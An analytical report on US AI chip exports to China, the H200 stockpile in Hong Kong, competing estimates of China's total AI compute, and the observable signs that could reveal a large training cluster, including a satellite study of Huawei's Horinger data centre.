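IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites reports that Chinese customers had ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia made another 250,000 by early March, then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month it announced that it would resume production, though it still did not know how many chips China would admit.

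The US Bureau of Industry and Security received requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). These were H200s and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. The licensing records run from December 2025 to May 2026. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals for about 75,000 H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The records mark them all as not shipped.

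Each purchase also needed approval from Beijing's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. In July a US Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few chips had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

The first substantial deliveries came that summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relays an August Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips, up to 100,000 per company, outside the mainland, and directed them to Hong Kong. By 6 November several major internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to one source in a Reuters article carried by CNA.

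The next table shows the most computation a single cluster of each size could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation, assuming every chip is an H200.

| What the figure counts | Chips | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| US licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Chinese orders reported by January 2026 | Over 2 million | Over 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| US licences approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 880,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
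| H200s in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| H200s delivered to one large company | 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The applications cover more than 300 times as many chips as any one of these companies had reportedly received.

### Who owned the stockpile

Nvidia's accounts suggest that Chinese customers had not yet bought most of the chips in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, the price IFP reports for Chinese buyers, 600,000 H200s would cost $16.2 billion. Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips to China, mostly H200s, were worth less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to July and $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, enough for at most about 122,000 chips in total. The other 480,000 or so probably still belonged to Nvidia or its partners, in which case the stockpile mostly reflected the sales Nvidia hoped to make. That estimate fits the August report, relayed by Tom's Hardware, that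 Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s it had built largely for Chinese customers.

The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, but an analyst can check whether it is plausible. Nvidia needed a US licence even to send the chips to Hong Kong. The approvals listed by Mathur include about 225,000 AMD chips, which leaves at most 655,000 for Nvidia. The figure is therefore possible, but the stock in Hong Kong would have used up more than 90% of Nvidia's share unless Washington approved more after May. American customs data offer a better check, since lawful H200s ship to China from the United States. If the figure is right, US exports to Hong Kong should include about $16 billion of these chips, nearly all after Kessler's testimony in July.

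It is also unclear how many H200s reached the mainland. The $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October would pay for about 89,000 chips. Deliveries of 10,000 chips per company would add up to that total only if about nine companies received them. If fewer did, some of the chips Nvidia had sold were probably still in Hong Kong.

Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong can't power the chips, which would prevent companies from installing them there and using them remotely. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that xAI's Colossus needed, 600,000 H200s would require about 900 megawatts.

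On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and, according to AsiaOne, did not say whether the halt was permanent. A Chinese company that already owns chips in Hong Kong needs only Beijing's permission to bring them to the mainland, but no one can use the chips Nvidia still owns unless it resumes sales.

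The halt may not last. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 1 December he testified to members of Congress investigating how the company's most advanced chips had reached China, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

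### What Beijing's approvals reveal

The stockpile resulted from decisions by Nvidia and the US government, so it is weak evidence of Chinese plans. China's import approvals are better evidence because they show which companies the Chinese government wants to have the chips, and sometimes what it wants the chips used for.

The Information reported in July that Beijing had indicated it might let some companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy a limited number of H200s for training. According to CNA's summary of the report, the approvals might cover fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. If the report is accurate, Beijing was reserving its scarcest chips for training. Few other purchase records show what the chips are for.

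However, the way Beijing divided the chips is evidence against a concentrated effort. In one cluster, 200,000 H200s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a third more than the estimate for Grok-3. Divided equally among the ten or so companies with American licences, they would give each company about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eighth of that estimate. The reported deliveries look like an equal split. A government preparing one very large run would have had little reason to give competing companies the same number of chips.

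Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that one company would receive most of the approved chips if Beijing were backing a concentrated effort, and a 5% chance otherwise. An analyst who initially put the probability of such an effort at 10% would raise it to 57% after seeing one company receive most of the chips, or lower it to about 4% after seeing an even split. The stockpile would barely change the analyst's estimate, because Nvidia had the same reason to build it whether or not Beijing was backing such an effort.

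Equal rations are weaker evidence if companies can pool their chips after delivery, or if the government later asks them to reserve capacity for a shared project. The 10,000 H200s also add to whatever each company already owned, so the limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP applies only to the new chips. Outsiders know about the approvals only from unnamed sources, who may not have heard of a secret allocation to a state laboratory.

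If Beijing began concentrating chips in one company, the first sign would probably be unequal approvals. A company would need about 150,000 H200s to match Grok-3's training compute in 90 days, which would leave no more than 50,000 of a national quota of 200,000 for everyone else. Beijing might also let one company bring in its full allowance while requiring others to keep theirs in Hong Kong, or it might approve deliveries to a single new site.

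Any such shift would also need Washington's approval. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated local news report, says that Nvidia applied in December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. In one cluster, those chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Washington had approved 75,000 by May, enough for about half of Grok-3's training compute.

In November 2026 the United States restricted chip sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. If Beijing then raises every company's H200 ration, it may simply be replacing computing power that Chinese companies used to rent abroad.

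### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards for over $35 billion. That is more than twice the value of the H200s in Hong Kong. But the RTX Pro 5500 is designed for powerful desktop computers, and the companies wanted it mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

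The card's memory helps explain why. The card has 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The parameters of DeepSeek's R1 take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so eight of the cards, which hold 672 gigabytes, would have almost no room left for users' conversations. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes.

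Slower links matter even more for a large training run, because thousands of cards would have to wait for one another's results at every step. Nvidia can sell the card in China without a licence, so under the April 2025 rule both its memory and its links to other chips must be slower than the H20's. The cards would be more useful for running models that fit on one or a few of them. They could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so the order has some bearing on training.

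Companies will probably receive only a small part of their orders. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10%. For the three companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Nvidia expected to begin commercial deliveries in early 2027. Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million cards, while another source put Nvidia's maximum worldwide output in 2027 at 3 million. As with the H20 in early 2025, the shortage may have led some buyers to inflate their orders.

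The orders show how badly Chinese companies wanted computing power. In 2025 some of them had declined to buy a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it too expensive for its performance and hoped that Washington would allow better chips. Washington later allowed them, but Beijing kept most of them out. By October 2026 Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (Tom's Hardware). Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference, so their orders for Nvidia cards suggest that they couldn't get enough suitable Chinese ones.

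### Prices on the unofficial market

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by CNA. At the licensed price, the eight chips alone would cost $216,000. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

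EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) distinguishes asking prices from completed sales. It also reports a university procurement result from 21 October that priced two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The server price works out at 750,000 yuan per chip, but that includes other parts. These are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so some buyers were probably paying well below the highest quotes.

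Even the university's price was more than twice the licensed one. Hundreds of thousands of H200s were being held in Hong Kong, so the shortage on the mainland was due largely to import restrictions. The prices don't show what buyers wanted the chips for. A cloud company with paying customers might bid as much for a server as a developer preparing a training run, and a dealer might buy one only to resell it.

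Analysts could learn more from price changes by comparing them with changes in the stockpile. If Beijing released 200,000 chips to many companies, asking prices on the unofficial market would probably fall, because fewer buyers would need it. If the Hong Kong stockpile shrank by 200,000 and prices stayed high, the chips might have gone to one organisation that kept them all. They might also have gone to another country, so analysts would need to check Hong Kong's export records before concluding that one organisation had them.

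## Estimates of China's total stock of AI chips

Analysts who agree on the facts can differ by 600,000 H100-equivalents in their estimates of China's total, depending on whether they define it to include the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. US licensing rules treat these chips as already in China, but Nvidia or its partners probably own most of them, and mainland developers can't use them.

Estimates can count chips by ownership, location or access. An ownership count includes chips that belong to Chinese organisations, wherever the chips are. A location count includes chips inside China, whoever owns them. An access count includes any chips Chinese organisations can use, including those they rent abroad.

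In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these chips add 37,500 H100-equivalents to a count of China's chips by access, but nothing to counts by ownership or location. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for US licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Those chips would have counted as Chinese by ownership and access, but not by location. The US government returned the applications without acting on them.

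### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers only chips that physically reached China by the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

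For diversion, Epoch AI listed allegations from indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro-related case and Megaspeed make up nearly 90% of that computing power. Megaspeed's share comes from the gap between the 136,000 or more GPUs it reportedly imported and the 86,000 or so that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected:

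*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ detection rate*

The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25%, this implies that about 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 reached China.

The detection rate is the main source of error. If investigators had detected only 10% of smuggling, the 130,000 detected would imply a total of 1.3 million, but at 80% it would imply about 160,000. Epoch AI chose its rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where it puts detection at 25% and 33%. There is no direct evidence that chip smuggling is detected about as often.

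Epoch AI estimated how many smuggled chips were resold in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a log scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to nearly 150,000. Its full model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The number of chips per seller is the weakest input, because the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 but contacted only 25, and its report was vague about how much they sold.

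Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which produced a narrower range than either had alone. The narrower range is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent. But both methods rely partly on the same cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range.

### ChinaTalk's count of supply

In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an access count. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up four categories:

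| Category | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million.

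The estimate of legal purchases has the narrowest range because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese designers. The main uncertainty about these chips is how much computing power each one actually provides.

The estimate of rented chips is the least certain. Zakaria listed data centres abroad with known or suspected Chinese customers, assigned each a range, and added an allowance for sites he had not found. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, but none would tell him. The size of the rental market doesn't narrow the range much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent, nearly nine times Zakaria's estimate of what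 China rents.

ChinaTalk's later work suggests that the April figure was too high. By November 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters suitable for advanced training. It also found that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants were probably Chinese, had added about 700,000 between January and October. If the 1.2 million includes those chips, Chinese companies were renting only about 500,000 H100-equivalents in such clusters at the end of 2025. Smaller rented clusters could explain some of the difference between that number and the April figure of one million.

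### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

In a companion ChinaTalk article published a day later, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino calculated how many chips China's AI systems would need for the work they do.

1. He estimated that chatbots, business services, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
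2. He assumed that 55% of deployed inference chips are busy at any moment, which implies 431,000 deployed.
3. He put China's training at 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. He started from the 2.8 million hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added half for suspected under-reporting, and allowed for many runs by about twenty developers. If each training chip works 2,336 hours a year, this requires 128,000.
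4. Together these make about 558,000. He assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are operating at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The last step divides by an operating rate of 20%, which multiplies the estimate by five. Corvino chose that rate from conversations and from ranges that other people had proposed. A rate of 10% would give 5.6 million chips, and 30% would give 1.9 million. He warns that each percentage point changes the estimate by roughly 186,000 chips, but that is the average between 10% and 30%. The change is about 140,000 chips per point near 20%, and about 500,000 between 10% and 11%.

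The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of chips in use at a given moment, but he applies it to the 558,000, which already includes idle inference chips and training chips between runs. The number in use would be the 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published estimate.

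A single national utilization rate also hides large differences between kinds of chip. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that advanced capacity is scarce in China while some lower- and mid-tier capacity goes underused. The reasons include software that runs poorly on the available chips and poor matching of supply with customers. The national rate could therefore be 20% even if the country's best clusters were almost fully occupied.

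Zakaria and Corvino did not share their results until both had finished, and ChinaTalk presents the match at 2.8 million as a sign that they may be right. The match is weak support, because Corvino's range would have been consistent with any supply estimate between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. He also describes his total as the chips China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's is chips rented abroad. If Corvino's total leaves out rentals, it should be compared with Zakaria's total without them, which is 1.8 million.

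### A forecast for 2026

In the first half of 2026, Erich Grunewald, who had co-written an earlier estimate of chip smuggling for the think tank CNAS, forecast how much computing power China would acquire that year. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a Blackwell chip equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so his forecast is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. He left out rented chips because the Chinese customers would not own them.

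Grunewald expected about 60% of the total to be legally imported H200s, or about 480,000 chips. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with at most about 122,000 by October, and CNA's sources mention only small quantities arriving by indirect routes. His H200 figure was therefore probably at least about four times too high.

Grunewald's estimate for Huawei, a quarter of his forecast, was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That was probably too low, since Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is 880,000. Much of the difference may come from the Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't use the scarce high-bandwidth memory that Grunewald expected would limit production.

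Combining Epoch AI's figure for Huawei chips, a count of 122,000 H200s, and Grunewald's figure for everything else gives about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is above his central estimate but well inside his range. The two large errors partly cancel in the total, but the mix of chips matters a great deal for training, because a developer could do much more with 480,000 H200s in one cluster than with the same rated computing power in 950PRs.

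### Comparing the totals

IFP published a broader estimate in autumn 2026, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports, citing the South China Morning Post. IFP put China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rented abroad, and expected 8.8 million in 2027.

The Chinese government publishes totals in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. The industry ministry counted 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports an industry forecast of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for the year. Neither article gives the number format. The ministry's total equals about 2.2 million H100s if it counts 16-bit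 operations, or 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

| Estimate | What it counts | Date | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smuggling | Location: smuggled chips only | End of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply | Access: chips in China plus rentals abroad | Published April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| The same, without rentals | Location | Published April 2026 | 1.8 million | Not given |
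| ChinaTalk, demand | Mainly ownership: all chips bought | Published April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.9 to 5.6 million |
| Grunewald | Ownership: new chips only | During 2026 | 800,000 | 375,000 to 1.5 million |
| IFP | Access | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 million | Not given |
| ChinaTalk, revised model | Access | November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | Not given |
| Industry ministry | Probably location | June 2026 | 1.1 or 2.2 million | Not given |

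ChinaTalk states that rentals supply roughly a fifth of China's total. Given the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents, that implies a total of about 6 million, a figure ChinaTalk did not publish itself.

Some of the widest gaps in the table arise because the estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's 660,000 covers only smuggled chips, and Grunewald's 800,000 covers only one year's additions. Most of the gap between Epoch AI's total for China and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million disappears when both count chips by location. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public smuggling allegations equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that China got about 1.2 million in those two ways. Adding the 660,000 smuggled gives almost 1.9 million, close to ChinaTalk's count by location of 1.8 million. The match is not independent confirmation, because Zakaria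 took the Nvidia and Huawei figures in ChinaTalk's estimate from Epoch AI.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree about the facts of smuggling. Epoch AI's figure is nearly 50% higher because it counts more smuggled chips (about 466,000, compared with ChinaTalk's 378,000) and assumes that more of them were Blackwells. Better evidence from inside the trade could settle how many chips were smuggled and how many were Blackwells. The two totals are closer than their components because ChinaTalk's lower figure for smuggling happens to offset its higher one for legal and domestic chips.

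IFP and ChinaTalk also seem to disagree about the facts in late 2026. Their figures for rented chips are similar, so most of the gap between IFP's total of 4.6 million and ChinaTalk's 6 million must come from their counts of chips inside China. IFP's figures imply 3.6 million there, and ChinaTalk's imply 4.8 million. Neither published summary is detailed enough to show whether the difference comes from smuggling, Chinese production or how each source counts chips in Hong Kong.

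### A large cluster can disappear in the total

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than half the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok-3. Its estimated capacity is 3% of ChinaTalk's supply-side total, and the range around that total is as wide as the capacity of 37 such sites.

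Suppose a Chinese developer secretly bought another 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match Grok-3's training run in 90 days. This would raise the true national total from 2.8 million to 2.95 million. If the errors in ChinaTalk's estimate follow a bell curve on a log scale, a new estimate of 2.95 million would be about 1.02 times as likely with the secret cluster as without it. An analyst who had thought such a cluster 10% likely would raise that to 10.1%.

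The demand-side method is no more sensitive. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would use nearly three-quarters of all the training hours that Corvino assumed for China in a year. Adding it would raise his estimate from 2.8 million to about 3.3 million, but so would lowering the assumed operating rate from 20% to 17%.

If the developer built the cluster from chips already in China, the national total would not change at all.

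Changes in an estimate can be more informative than its level, since an error that affects every edition equally cancels out. But estimates also change when researchers learn about past events or correct mistakes. News of the Super Micro-related case raised ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. That increase is almost as large as Horinger, so an analyst who watched only the totals might have mistaken it for a new cluster. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from its world total after finding that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from another category.

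The national total also rules out almost no training run that anyone is likely to attempt. Used together for nine months at 40% utilisation, the 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the top of ChinaTalk's range could supply nearly a hundred times the compute used to train Grok-3. Estimates for individual companies and sites can set much more useful limits.

### Failures and ageing

A running total of chips sold still includes chips that have stopped working. ChinaTalk did not subtract burnt-out chips from its count. Smuggled chips may be the worst affected because Nvidia would not service them, though other engineers may be able to make some repairs. If, for illustration, 5% of chips failed permanently each year, China would lose about 90,000 of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's location count in the first year, slightly more than Horinger's total.

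Chips that still work also become less useful for the largest training runs as they age. IFP finds that developers have used each generation for frontier training for roughly four years, and it expected the H100 generation to remain in use throughout 2026. The A100s and A800s in ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases, about 100,000 H100-equivalents, are already past that age. Once the H800s pass that age too, nearly half of the 460,000 will be too old by this measure, and most of the rest will be H20s, which are slow at arithmetic.

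An analyst looking for a very large run should therefore give recent purchases more weight than the total stock. Old chips still matter because a company that uses A100s to serve its users can keep more of its newer chips for training.

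## Signs that chips are being gathered into one cluster

Gathering scattered accelerators into one cluster takes months, and outsiders can see some of the work. They could learn more about a coming training run from this work than from another chip purchase.

### What turns chips into a cluster

The chips have to be compatible, ideally all the same model with the same software. Someone who collected A100s, H20s and Ascend 910Cs from ten owners would probably end up with three smaller clusters in one building.

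The fastest links join chips within a server or rack. Huawei extends them across several racks in its CloudMatrix 384, which connects all 384 of its Ascend 910C chips to one another, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Such a system is called a "supernode", a group of machines that operates as a single logical computer (Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026)).

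A larger cluster also needs an outer network between its servers or supernodes. This consists of switches, which direct data from one machine to another, and optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. The more chips the network joins, the more layers of switches it needs. With 128 ports per switch, two layers can join at most 8,192 chips at full speed, and three layers can join 524,288. The number of switches is:

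*two layers: 3 × chips ÷ ports per switch*

*three layers: 5 × chips ÷ ports per switch*

Fifty separate clusters of 2,000 chips need about 2,300 switches in total, while one cluster of 100,000 needs about 3,900. If every link is optical, the single cluster also needs 600,000 optical modules, compared with 400,000 for the separate clusters. Many operators save money by giving the upper layers of the network less capacity, which would make the difference smaller.

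Fast storage lets the operator save the run's progress and restart after a breakdown. A model with a trillion parameters might need 14 terabytes for each saved copy, and writing that in half a minute would require a speed of about 470 gigabytes per second. The site also needs enough electricity and cooling to run all the chips at once. At the 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator that xAI's Colossus needed, 100,000 accelerators would need about 150 megawatts.

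Once the chips are installed, the operator has to find the faulty parts. Owners send back 10% to 15% of Nvidia's Hopper chips within two weeks of installation, according to an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis summarized in TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026). If 10% of 100,000 new chips failed in two weeks, one would fail every two minutes, far too often for a run that needs them all. Operators therefore test new clusters for weeks and replace the weak chips before starting a long run.

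### What outsiders might see

The next table gives an innocent explanation for each sign and a rough estimate of the time between the sign and a run. The estimates allow three months to install servers in a finished building, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* does for a site in Inner Mongolia, and about a month for testing.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Probable delay before a run |
|---|---|---|
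| Dense cooling and a large power supply at one site | A cloud company is expanding | A few months to 2 years |
| Tender for one large connected system | A region wants a shared public facility | 6 months to more than 2 years |
| Switches and optical modules for a large outer network | The owner is replacing an old network | 2 to 6 months |
| Deliveries from several owners to one site | A landlord houses servers for many tenants | 4 to 6 months |
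| Delivery of rack-scale systems | The buyer wants to serve a very large model | About 4 months |
| Cancelled leases or withdrawn cloud capacity | A contract ended or demand fell | Weeks if the chips already share a network, 4 to 6 months if they must move |

Network equipment is a better sign when an analyst can tell what it connects. The CloudMatrix 384 supernode uses 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. That is 18 per accelerator, so a company that installed 100,000 Ascend 910Cs in these supernodes would need 1.8 million modules, even if each supernode served its own users and never exchanged data with another. This is three times as many as the outer network needs in the earlier example, so a surge in orders for optical modules may show only that companies are buying more supernodes.

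Supernodes are useful for inference as well as training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes a CloudMatrix supernode as about the right size to serve a model as large as DeepSeek V4. According to Global Times, Huawei says more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes are already in use. So another order for supernodes is weak evidence of a large training run, but an order for the switches to connect 200 of them would be much stronger evidence.

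An owner can also add a fast network to chips it has already installed, so a site that lacks a training network now may have one six months later. Pilz and colleagues put the cost at about 10% to 20% of the whole system, which would be $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion for a system that cost as much as Colossus. A network order of that size for a site that already has its chips would be among the best signs of preparation for training, because such a network is of little use for inference.

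Chip deliveries from several owners to one site are hard to interpret because many data centres rent space to competing companies. The evidence would be stronger if the chips were all one model and a single company ran the network. It could also help if the number of chips delivered matched the number withdrawn from cloud services. Suppose three cloud companies stopped renting out a total of 50,000 H800s, and about 50,000 H800s arrived at one site over the next few months. A contract dispute or weak demand could explain the withdrawals, but not the arrivals at one site.

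Cancellations are too common in China to mean much by themselves. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that buyers cancelled 11 data-centre projects in 2023 but more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025). State investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, so there were also many more projects to cancel. Reuters attributed the cancellations to local governments' growing concern about returns.

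Tenders for large systems have also become ordinary. China had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) describes a government plan that includes clusters of more than 10,000 cards as a goal. A tender would therefore have to be for something like 100,000 accelerators to stand out, and even systems of that size are becoming less unusual. One such system opened in Zhengzhou in July 2026, construction of a second has begun, and JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads have announced plans for another.

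The warning time depends heavily on whether a suitable building already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. But xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for its Colossus 2 cluster on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August, according to SemiAnalysis (*xAI's Colossus 2*, 2025), the site had 119 chillers with about 200 megawatts of cooling capacity. A government in a hurry could convert a warehouse too, and outsiders might then have only about six months to notice.

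### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger, published in November 2026, shows how much an analyst can learn from a site whose owner discloses little. Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images towards a number of chips:

1. They identified the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat these could remove. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so this gives the power available to the servers. Four buildings with dense cooling came to 286 megawatts.
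2. They reduced this to about 216 megawatts, because operators had reportedly filled about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area.
3. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower. Moving fans also leave coloured "ghosts" in satellite images. Three of the buildings, with about 170 megawatts, were in operation by August 2026.
4. They assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
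5. They counted each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, which brought the total to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Two other measurements support the power estimate. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio*. The number of chips is less certain, since no outsider has seen inside the racks. The same method gives about 107,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei has filled every rack in the three operating buildings, and about 53,000 if it has filled half. Both figures are within the study's 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

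The analysts learned more from the cooling than from the buildings. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, and crews began clearing land for all three in October 2023. The West and South zones later received enough cooling for AI servers, but the North zone did not, so counting buildings would have greatly overestimated the site's AI capacity.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and about as much as the record-holder of August 2024, a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*.

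Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. IFP's figures imply that chips inside China total 3.6 million H100-equivalents, of which Horinger has about 2%, or between 1% and 4% across the study's range. That is far from a concentrated national effort, though a hidden or wrongly assessed site could be larger.

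Global Times reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026, described as the world's largest single AI computing unit, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 2 gigawatts would support about 950,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has. But that capacity is planned for the whole campus, and the opening doesn't show how many chips Envision has installed or whether one network connects them.

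### One site, perhaps several clusters

Horinger may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them (Epoch AI's *Data centers*). The next table shows how this affects the largest possible run, using Epoch AI's estimates for each building and assuming 90 days at 40% utilisation.

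| What the network joins | H100-equivalents | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| The largest operating building | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Both operating buildings in the South zone | 62,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
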